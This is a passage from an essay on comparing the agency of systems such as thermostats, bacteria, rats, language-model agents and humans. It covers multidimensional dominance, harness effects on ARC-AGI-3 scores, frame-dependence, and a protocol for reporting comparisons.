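If each of two systems is higher than the other on at least one dimension, neither has more agency overall, but we can still say which is higher on each dimension.

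Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a profile of (3, 3, 4, 3), dominates both ChatGPT-3.5 (2, 2, 3, 3) and AlphaGo (3, 1, 2, 1). Waymo's car also dominates AlphaGo. The other three pairs can't be ranked. For example, the car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality.

Dominance ranks fewer pairs as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that grades are continuous, so that ties don't occur, and that a system's grade on one dimension gives no information about its grades on the others. For two randomly chosen systems, each dimension is then like a fair coin toss that decides which of the two is higher. The probability that one particular system wins all k tosses is (1/2)ᵏ, and either system could be the winner, so

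P(one dominates the other) = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ = 2^(1−k)

This is 1/2 for two dimensions, 1/8 for four, 1/16 for five and 1/64 for seven.

The effect is just as strong in larger groups. Among six random systems, there are on average about 2.5 that no other system dominates with two dimensions, and 5.3 with five. *A correlation inequality for random points in a hypercube with some implications* (Jacobovic and Zuk, 2022) studies this number for random points in a k-dimensional cube. Engineers face the same problem when they compare designs by several objectives, such as cost and weight. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) describes how dominance becomes less able to separate designs as the number of objectives grows.

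Real capacities are probably correlated. Dung, for instance, expects long-term planning to go with general intelligence. If grades follow a bell curve and every two dimensions have a correlation of 0.5, the probability that one of two systems dominates the other on k dimensions is 2/(k + 1). This is because the differences between the systems behave like k + 1 independent random numbers from the same bell curve after one has been subtracted from all the others. The differences all have the same sign only if the subtracted number is the smallest or the largest, and each of these has a probability of 1/(k + 1). The probability of dominance is therefore 1/3 for five dimensions and 1/4 for seven, compared with 1/16 and 1/64 if the dimensions were independent.

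Negative correlation between dimensions makes it less likely that one of two agents dominates the other. With two dimensions and a correlation of −0.5, the probability falls from 1/2 to 1/3. In the simulated problems of *Pareto Local Optima of Multiobjective NK-Landscapes with Correlated Objectives* (2012), when many objectives were negatively correlated, hardly any solution had a neighbour that dominated it. AI developers could create a negative correlation between planning and efficacy by giving the best planners the fewest permissions.

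Coarse grades also allow more pairs of systems to be ranked, because two systems often tie on a dimension. With three levels on each of five independent dimensions, all equally common, about 26% of pairs could be ranked, against 6% if the grades were continuous. In Bent's four worked examples, every pair can be ranked. The vacuum cleaner, the language-model assistant, a set of simulated townspeople controlled by a language model and an imaginary autonomous research system form a single order in which each system dominates the one before it, so an ordered list would have conveyed the ranking just as well. But a tie on a coarse scale can hide a real difference, so a ranking that relies on ties may not hold under finer grading.

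### Why a single score misleads

Adding up the grades would rank almost any pair of systems, but the ranking can depend on arbitrary choices. If system A has grades of 4, 1 and 2 for efficacy, planning and reflection, and system B has 2, 4 and 2, neither dominates the other.

| Method | A (4, 1, 2) | B (2, 4, 2) | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the grades | 7 | 8 | B |
| Count efficacy twice | 11 | 10 | A |
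| Call the top efficacy grade 6 instead of 4 | 9 | 8 | A |

Changing the label of the top grade from 4 to 6 reverses the ranking, even though, unlike counting efficacy twice, it expresses no opinion about what matters. The grades only put systems in order, so 1, 2, 3, 6 contains the same information as 1, 2, 3, 4. Adding the grades makes sense only if the steps between them have definite sizes, so that moving from 3 to 4 on efficacy is worth as much as moving from 3 to 4 on planning, and none of the four accounts establishes that they do.

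If agent A dominates agent B, A has the higher total for every choice of positive weights and every relabelling that keeps the grades in order. If neither dominates, some weights favour A and others favour B. A total therefore adds nothing when one agent dominates the other, and otherwise the ranking depends on the numbers chosen.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not combine the whole profile into one score, but their efficacy scale adds two scores together. Except for systems that only observe, each efficacy grade is the sum of impact (1, 2 or 3) and environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical). A program with nearly complete control of a simulated world, an adviser whose suggestions people carry out to substantial effect, and a robot that can barely move a cup all get a 3, though they need different safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the table as a rough guide and say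 that the environment weights may need adjusting. Reporting impact and environment separately would distinguish these systems.

A score can be useful once somebody has chosen its purpose. Dung discusses two purposes that would need different weights. Autonomy, efficacy and planning seem relevant to whether an AI system could accumulate power against people's wishes, while the relevance of intentionality is unclear. Some philosophers think that reflectively endorsing one's interests might be enough for a system to matter morally for its own sake, which would make intentionality central to that question.

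Adding grades may be the wrong method even for a single purpose. If people can stop a system by refusing to carry out its suggestions, its direct power to cause harm is close to zero however well it plans. Multiplying the grades would reflect this, since a planning grade of 4 and an efficacy grade of 0 give 0, while two grades of 2 give 4. Adding them gives 4 in both cases. For Chai and Railton, combining several metrics into one measure of overall progress is a further challenge in evaluating AI.

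### Profiles of six systems

The table below defines three grades for each of six capacities. A grade of 0 means that there is no sign of the capacity.

| Capacity | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | responds directly to a few signals | combines signals to keep track of one thing | also recognises it when the signals change greatly |
| Action | makes a few fixed kinds of change | makes many kinds of change | also makes new means of action, such as tools or programs |
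| Memory | keeps a passing state | keeps lasting maps or associations | also keeps records of particular events |
| Goal-directedness | restores or approaches a state by fixed responses | also gets round obstacles | also adapts when its actions have new effects |
| Planning | compares the outcomes of single actions | compares sequences in one kind of task | compares sequences in many kinds of task |
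| Reflection | registers that its judgement may be wrong | also revises its reasoning | also evaluates its goals or reasons |

Some grades in the next table are based on experiments like the lever, maze and memory tests, and others on how the system works. A range means the grade is uncertain. The vacuum cleaner is the kind that stores a map and calculates routes. The language-model agent can use software and save notes but has no robot body.

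| System | Perception | Action | Memory | Goal-directedness | Planning | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: temperature | 1: switches heating | 0–1: one bit at most | 1: restores the set temperature | 0: predicts nothing | 0: no self-monitoring |
| *E. coli* | 1: a few chemicals | 1: swims, takes up food | 1: past few seconds | 1: drifts towards food | 0: no sign of prediction | 0: no sign of self-monitoring |
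| Robot vacuum cleaner | 2: bumps, wheel movements, images | 1: moves itself and dirt | 2: stored map | 2: drives round furniture | 2: calculates routes | 0: checks its battery, not its judgement |
| Rat | 3: same object from many angles | 2: digs, carries food, builds nests | 2–3: associations, perhaps events | 3: adapts when levers swap | 1–2: single outcomes, perhaps sequences | 0–1: may register uncertainty |
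| Language-model agent | 2–3: compares sources; constancy unclear | 2–3: writes programs, but acts only through software | 2–3: saves notes, but may not find them | 2–3: can adapt within a task, not always reliably | 2–3: plans many tasks; depth unclear | 0–2: corrects its text; self-monitoring unclear |
| Adult human | 3: same object from many angles | 3: makes tools | 3: remembers events | 3: changes methods | 3: plans in unfamiliar situations | 3: can reject a goal |

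Most of the uncertainty concerns the language-model agent. Its grade for reflection depends on whether it corrects its reasoning by monitoring itself or only by rereading its text. Its grade for action is uncertain because it can make new means of action by writing programs but can't pick up a cup.

Of the 15 pairs of systems, 12 can be ranked whatever the uncertain grades turn out to be. The human dominates the other five systems. The language-model agent dominates the vacuum cleaner, *E. coli* and the thermostat. The rat and the vacuum cleaner each dominate *E. coli* and the thermostat.

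Three pairs remain open:

- *E. coli* dominates a thermostat that has no memory, but ties with one that has two switching points.
- The rat dominates the vacuum cleaner only if it can compare sequences of actions. If it compares only single actions, the vacuum cleaner is higher on planning and neither dominates.
- Either the rat or the language-model agent might dominate the other, or neither might, depending on several uncertain grades.

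If grades on six four-step scales were independent, we would expect to rank only about 12% of pairs, or roughly two out of 15. The table ranks more because the six examples range from very simple to very complex systems, and because wide steps produce ties. The ranking also depends on which columns are included. On these grades a vacuum cleaner has more agency than a bacterium, which defenders of the organisational view would reject. They would want a column for self-maintenance, where the bacterium, the rat and the human would be higher than the three artefacts. Neither the vacuum cleaner nor the language-model agent would then dominate *E. coli*.

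Splitting the action column has a similar effect. If physical and digital action had separate grades, even the thermostat would score higher than the language-model agent on physical action, because it switches a heater and the agent acts only on software. The agent could then be ranked only against the human.

None of these rankings depends on where agency begins. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025), for example, uses a notion of agency based on deliberation. Someone who shares that notion can accept every grade in the thermostat's row and still deny that the thermostat is an agent.

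The human ranks highest partly because of how the scales are built. The top grade in each column describes something people can do, so no system could score above a person, however far ahead it planned. GPT-6 Astra's efficiency in unfamiliar games, for example, could raise its score no higher than the human's 3. If there were a further grade for planning better than people do, a language-model agent might score above the human on that dimension, and neither would then dominate the other.

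## What must be held fixed in a comparison

The profile of a language-model agent depends on what counts as part of it. The same model would score higher on action with a robot body and lower on memory without its saved notes. Grades also depend on which features an observer records, what the observer accepts as a goal or an adaptation, and how long the observation lasts. Two people who make these choices differently can give the same system different grades even if they agree on all the facts.

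### Where the system ends

Ants of many species mark their routes with scent. If a round trip to food takes two minutes by one path and four by another, each ant on the shorter path marks it twice as often. The scent there grows stronger, more ants follow it, and soon most use the shorter path, although no ant needs to have compared the two. It may therefore be right to conclude that the colony can choose a route by its length and that a single ant can't.

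With an octopus, the puzzle is whether a part of the animal can be an agent. About three-fifths of its nervous system is in its arms. When it brings food to its mouth, the arm's own nerves determine where the arm bends, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, argues that the arm meets the criteria for agents that Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, propose:

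- interactivity, responding to a stimulus by a change of state
- autonomy, the ability to change state without a stimulus
- adaptability, the ability to change the rules by which its state changes

Figà-Talamanca nevertheless denies that the arm is an agent, because it lacks what he calls functional unity. A system with functional unity generates its own goals and pursues them. The arm pursues only the octopus's goals, and the brain may generate goals but can't pursue them alone. Only the whole animal qualifies. He imagines a severed arm that grips food and bends exactly as before, with the same nervous activity. Nobody could say whether it was fetching the food, inspecting it or twitching. He takes the same view of AI systems. The software in a self-driving car calculates a route, but its activity counts as driving only because a person has decided where to go.

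One objection is that a sailor's work also makes full sense only as part of navigating the ship, yet the sailor is plainly an agent. Figà-Talamanca replies that we can recognise what a single sailor does as intentional even if we ignore the rest of the crew, which we can't do with a compass or an AI system. This is plausible for a route planner but less so for a language-model agent. An experimenter can test whether such an agent is heading for a certain square on a grid by moving the square, without knowing who told it to go there. Somebody else still supplied the goal, but that concerns where the goal came from rather than whether anyone can recognise it.

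He also considers a car whose software diverts it to a petrol station when fuel is low. In his view, the software preserves the car, not itself. But if the car and its software count as one system, that system is refuelling itself, so whether this is self-preservation depends on what is counted as part of the system.

### A model, its harness and its copies

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games, show how much the boundary can matter for a language model. The model plays through a harness, the software that runs it, shows it each state of the game and controls what it can remember. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported that the best score for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves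 the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

Those two runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. Comparing the results for every setting separates the effect of reasoning effort from that of the other difference between the runs.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
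|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |

At maximum effort, changing the harness adds 35.9 points. Changing the effort level affects the score greatly with the Standard harness, but by at most 3.2 points with the Provider Adapter. Any estimate of how much extra reasoning helps Astra on these games therefore has to name the harness.

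OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) suggests why the harness matters so much. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, lost its private reasoning after every action under the official harness. It could still see past moves and brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed older material instead of dropping it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize's own runs of Astra also suggest that the harness matters.

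Astra's two scores are both valid, for different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. It is a mistake to compare a score from one with a score from the other. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including the technology news site's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, with which Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's. TNW adds that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness built by Nvidia.

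Figures for people need the same care. ARC Prize says that humans can solve all the games, while OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. These claims are compatible because the first presumably describes what people can solve between them, and the second averages individual scores, which depend on how few actions each person used.

A group of copies of one model can also do much better than a single copy. If one copy solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent copies solves it is

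1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

This is probably too optimistic, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The group also needs a way to pick out the right answer, or nobody can use it.

### The level of description

Two observers who agree on the boundary may still record different features of what is inside it. Floridi and Sanders call such a set of features a level of abstraction, and hold that whether something is an agent depends on the level. At a very abstract level, an agent is anything that affects its surroundings. Floridi (2013) points out in *The Ethics of Information* that an observer at this level cannot distinguish a woman from an earthquake. He therefore adds the criteria of interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, and applies them only to what an observer can see at the chosen level.

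A robot vacuum cleaner that starts every morning at ten can pass or fail the autonomy criterion depending on what the observer records. An observer who records only the robot and the floor sees it start without any stimulus, so it seems autonomous. An observer who also records wireless signals finds that the owner's phone sends a command at ten, so the start is a response to that command. If the robot had its own clock and schedule, both observers would see it start without an outside stimulus.

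Floridi gives an example of a system that is an agent at one level but not at another, equally natural one. In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built Menace, a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses, from matchboxes and beads. In simplified form, it has a matchbox for each position and a colour of bead for each possible move. A person draws a bead at random to choose the machine's move. After a win she adds beads of the colours that led to it, and after a loss she removes some.

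Suppose a box contains two red beads and two blue ones, so the machine plays red half the time. If red leads to a win and the person adds three red beads, the probability of red rises to 5/7, or about 71%. The machine is therefore adaptable to an observer who records a hundred games, but not to one who records a single game, during which the probabilities stay fixed. Its adaptability also depends on whether the person is counted as part of the system, because the matchboxes learn nothing unless somebody moves the beads.

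Some levels are still better than others for a given purpose. The beads now in the box are enough to predict Menace's next move, but predictions of how it will play next month will be worse without a record of how its probabilities change.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency requires choosing a reference frame. Its definition of agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, requires a system to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have goals, and adapt to pursue them. A reference frame is a set of four commitments that settle whether a system has each of these properties.

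In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a stick in a person's hand may be part of what she acts and observes with, or just another object, depending on what she is doing. Similarly, if a learning program processes its inputs through a neural network, one can draw the program's boundary around the whole network, or only around the last few layers and treat the earlier ones as part of the environment. Important quantities, such as which policy is best, can change with the boundary. Abel and colleagues accept that the boundary may seem different from the other properties, because choosing it amounts to choosing which system to discuss, so they don't rest their case on it alone.

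A bird's wingbeat starts in the bird, but when a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the wall's movement starts outside it. In less obvious cases, what counts as the source of an action depends on which variables a causal model includes. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the results of their own test for agents depend on this choice too. By that test, a causal model of a thermostat contains an agent only if the model also includes the thermostat's design process.

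Any behaviour is consistent with some goal. We might attribute to a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 °C the goal of doing so, and to a rock the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Formally, if a reward function gives zero for every outcome, all behaviour earns the maximum reward, so every system behaves as if it were pursuing that reward. Separating meaningful goals from trivial ones requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals or for goals that help prediction.

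Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. If any change in output counts, a policy that always gives the same action for the same input adapts whenever the input changes, but it never adapts if only a change in the policy itself counts. Since agency requires all four properties, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to a reference frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they say they have neither a rigorous mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof.

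Kagan and colleagues object that this view makes agency a property of a perspective, not an objective feature of the system. But a quantity can be relative to a frame and still be objective. If a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h, her speed is 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Anyone can check either figure, and neither depends on opinion. Astra's score of 62.7% with the Standard harness is objective in the same way.

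The comparison with speed has limits, because physicists can convert a speed in one frame into a speed in another, but nobody could have calculated Astra's 99.9% from its 62.7%. Abel and colleagues also describe the commitments in a frame as arbitrary. If every frame were as good as any other, Kagan and colleagues would be right that the question "Is it an agent?" has no objective answer until somebody names a frame. However, Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a suitable standard. That standard would rule out the rock's supposed goal of convincing people that it is a rock.

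Some of the dependence also comes from where people draw the line for applying a word, and a more detailed description removes it. Whether a man of 180 cm is tall depends on whom he is compared with, but his height doesn't. Similarly, a simple thermostat's output varies with the temperature, while its rule stays the same. Observers who report both facts can agree about the thermostat even if they disagree about whether to call it adaptive. Dependence on the choice of boundary and variables is harder to remove, because measuring anything requires deciding what to measure.

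Kagan and colleagues' own classification also depends on such choices, since a system's class depends on which variables count as its state and which as its rule. A verdict that stays the same in every reasonable frame may still give them what they want from an objective feature. A rat that learns that two levers have swapped functions is adaptive whether adaptation means any change in output or only a change in policy. A simple thermostat is adaptive only in the first sense.

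### How long to watch

To illustrate his criteria, Floridi supposes that we observe everything through an ordinary video camera for 30 seconds. A rock then doesn't count as interacting with its surroundings. It would if we could observe long-term effects such as erosion.

A plant is a more interesting case, because it may do something more than wear away. Suppose a seedling bends towards a window, approaching its final angle of 40° according to

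angle = 40° × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where t is the time since it was placed there and τ, which sets the speed of the response, is two hours. After 30 seconds it has bent by less than 0.2°, which nobody would notice on the video. After six hours it has bent by 38°. The observer can then turn the pot round. If the stem bends back towards the window, the plant is responding to light and not simply growing in a fixed direction.

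The interval between observations matters as well as the total time. One photograph an hour would show the seedling bending but miss nearly everything *E. coli* does, since the bacterium changes direction about once a second. A fairer comparison would give each system time for the same number of responses rather than the same number of minutes. For a language-model agent, steps are usually a better unit than hours, because a faster computer would shorten the run without changing what the agent does.

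A longer period can also change which system is under observation. A bacterium may die from an antibiotic without ever changing how it responds to the drug. Over many generations, its lineage may become resistant because resistant cells leave more descendants. That the lineage adapted doesn't show that any single cell did. Similarly, a language model's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation, while a developer's successive models improve from year to year. Anyone who says that "the model" learned over the year is describing a series of models and the people who trained them.

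### What a result is evidence of

Performance is what a system does on a test, while competence is the capacity the test is supposed to reveal. Kagan and colleagues give the example of the best player losing a poker game that she would probably have won with different cards. They also point out that a brain doesn't lose its capacity for agency just because the body can't carry out the intended actions.

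Failing a test is strong evidence that a system lacks a capacity only if systems with that capacity rarely fail. Suppose systems with the capacity pass 60% of the time, because other difficulties often make them fail, and systems without it pass 10% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds that a system has the capacity by 0.6/0.1 = 6, but a failure only divides them by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. If the experimenter removes the other difficulties, so that capable systems pass 95% of the time, a failure divides the odds by 0.9/0.05 = 18. Before concluding that a system lacks a capacity, an experimenter should therefore check that the system could detect the relevant signals, retain what it needed to remember and produce the required response.

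A system can also succeed without the capacity under test. Clever Hans, a horse exhibited in Berlin in the early 1900s, answered sums by tapping a hoof. He was usually right, but only if he could see somebody who knew the answer. He had learned to stop tapping when that person relaxed slightly. Investigators discovered this by having people ask him questions whose answers they didn't know. Kagan and colleagues cite computer programs that try to keep exploring as many combinations of actions and situations as possible, and that can perform as well as programs that maximise a reward. A high reward therefore doesn't show that a program was pursuing it.

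Extra equipment can also produce a success that isn't due to the model alone. In a separate set of runs, ARC Prize let Astra write and execute code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote a program to solve mazes, then others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols. The people who took the test had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so ARC Prize attributes the results of these runs to the model and its tools together. It would be fairer to compare these runs with the performance of programmers using their computers.

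Researchers can also raise a score by choosing which runs to report. Two Stanford researchers quoted in TNW use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points above the system's true mean. Scores also depend on the scoring rules. For example, METR's time horizons depend on whether cheating counts as success.

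Kagan and colleagues are right to distrust behaviour when the only evidence is a single performance, but experimenters can often tell different mechanisms apart by changing the conditions. The devaluation tests, for example, gave good evidence of how rats choose their actions without anyone looking inside their brains.

Researchers need to know a system's mechanism as well as its behaviour when rival explanations predict the same result in every feasible experiment, as they would for a planning system and an enormous look-up table that matched it. They also need to know the mechanism when it is part of how the capacity is defined, as it is for self-monitoring. Knowing the mechanism helps when a test would be too dangerous, such as giving an agent access to a power station to see whether it would misuse it. But researchers must also show that the mechanism they find, such as a map in a network's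 activity, affects what the system does.

### A protocol for reporting a comparison

A report that compares two agents should give the following information for each of them:

1. **System:** the parts that count as the agent, including any tools, memory, helpers or copies.
2. **Description:** the features recorded, and any important ones left out.
3. **Standard:** the capacity tested, and what counts as having it or having more of it.
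4. **Time:** how long the observation lasted, how often the observer took measurements, and how quickly the system normally responds.
5. **Conditions:** prior training, instructions, equipment, number of attempts and any limit on cost or effort.
6. **Results:** every run, or the rule for choosing which runs to report.
7. **Other explanations:** ways of passing without the capacity or failing despite it, and the evidence against them, including any evidence about mechanism.
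8. **Sensitivity:** which changes to the first five items reverse the verdict, and which ones nobody has tried.

Astra played the ARC-AGI-3 games more efficiently than people when the model ran with the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning effort. It used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, which was the median among members of the public who completed the level and so leaves out people who failed. The games had fixed rules and definite goals, which limits what the result shows about less orderly surroundings. The same model scored only 62.7% with the Standard harness, so the efficiency should be attributed to the model and the Provider Adapter together.
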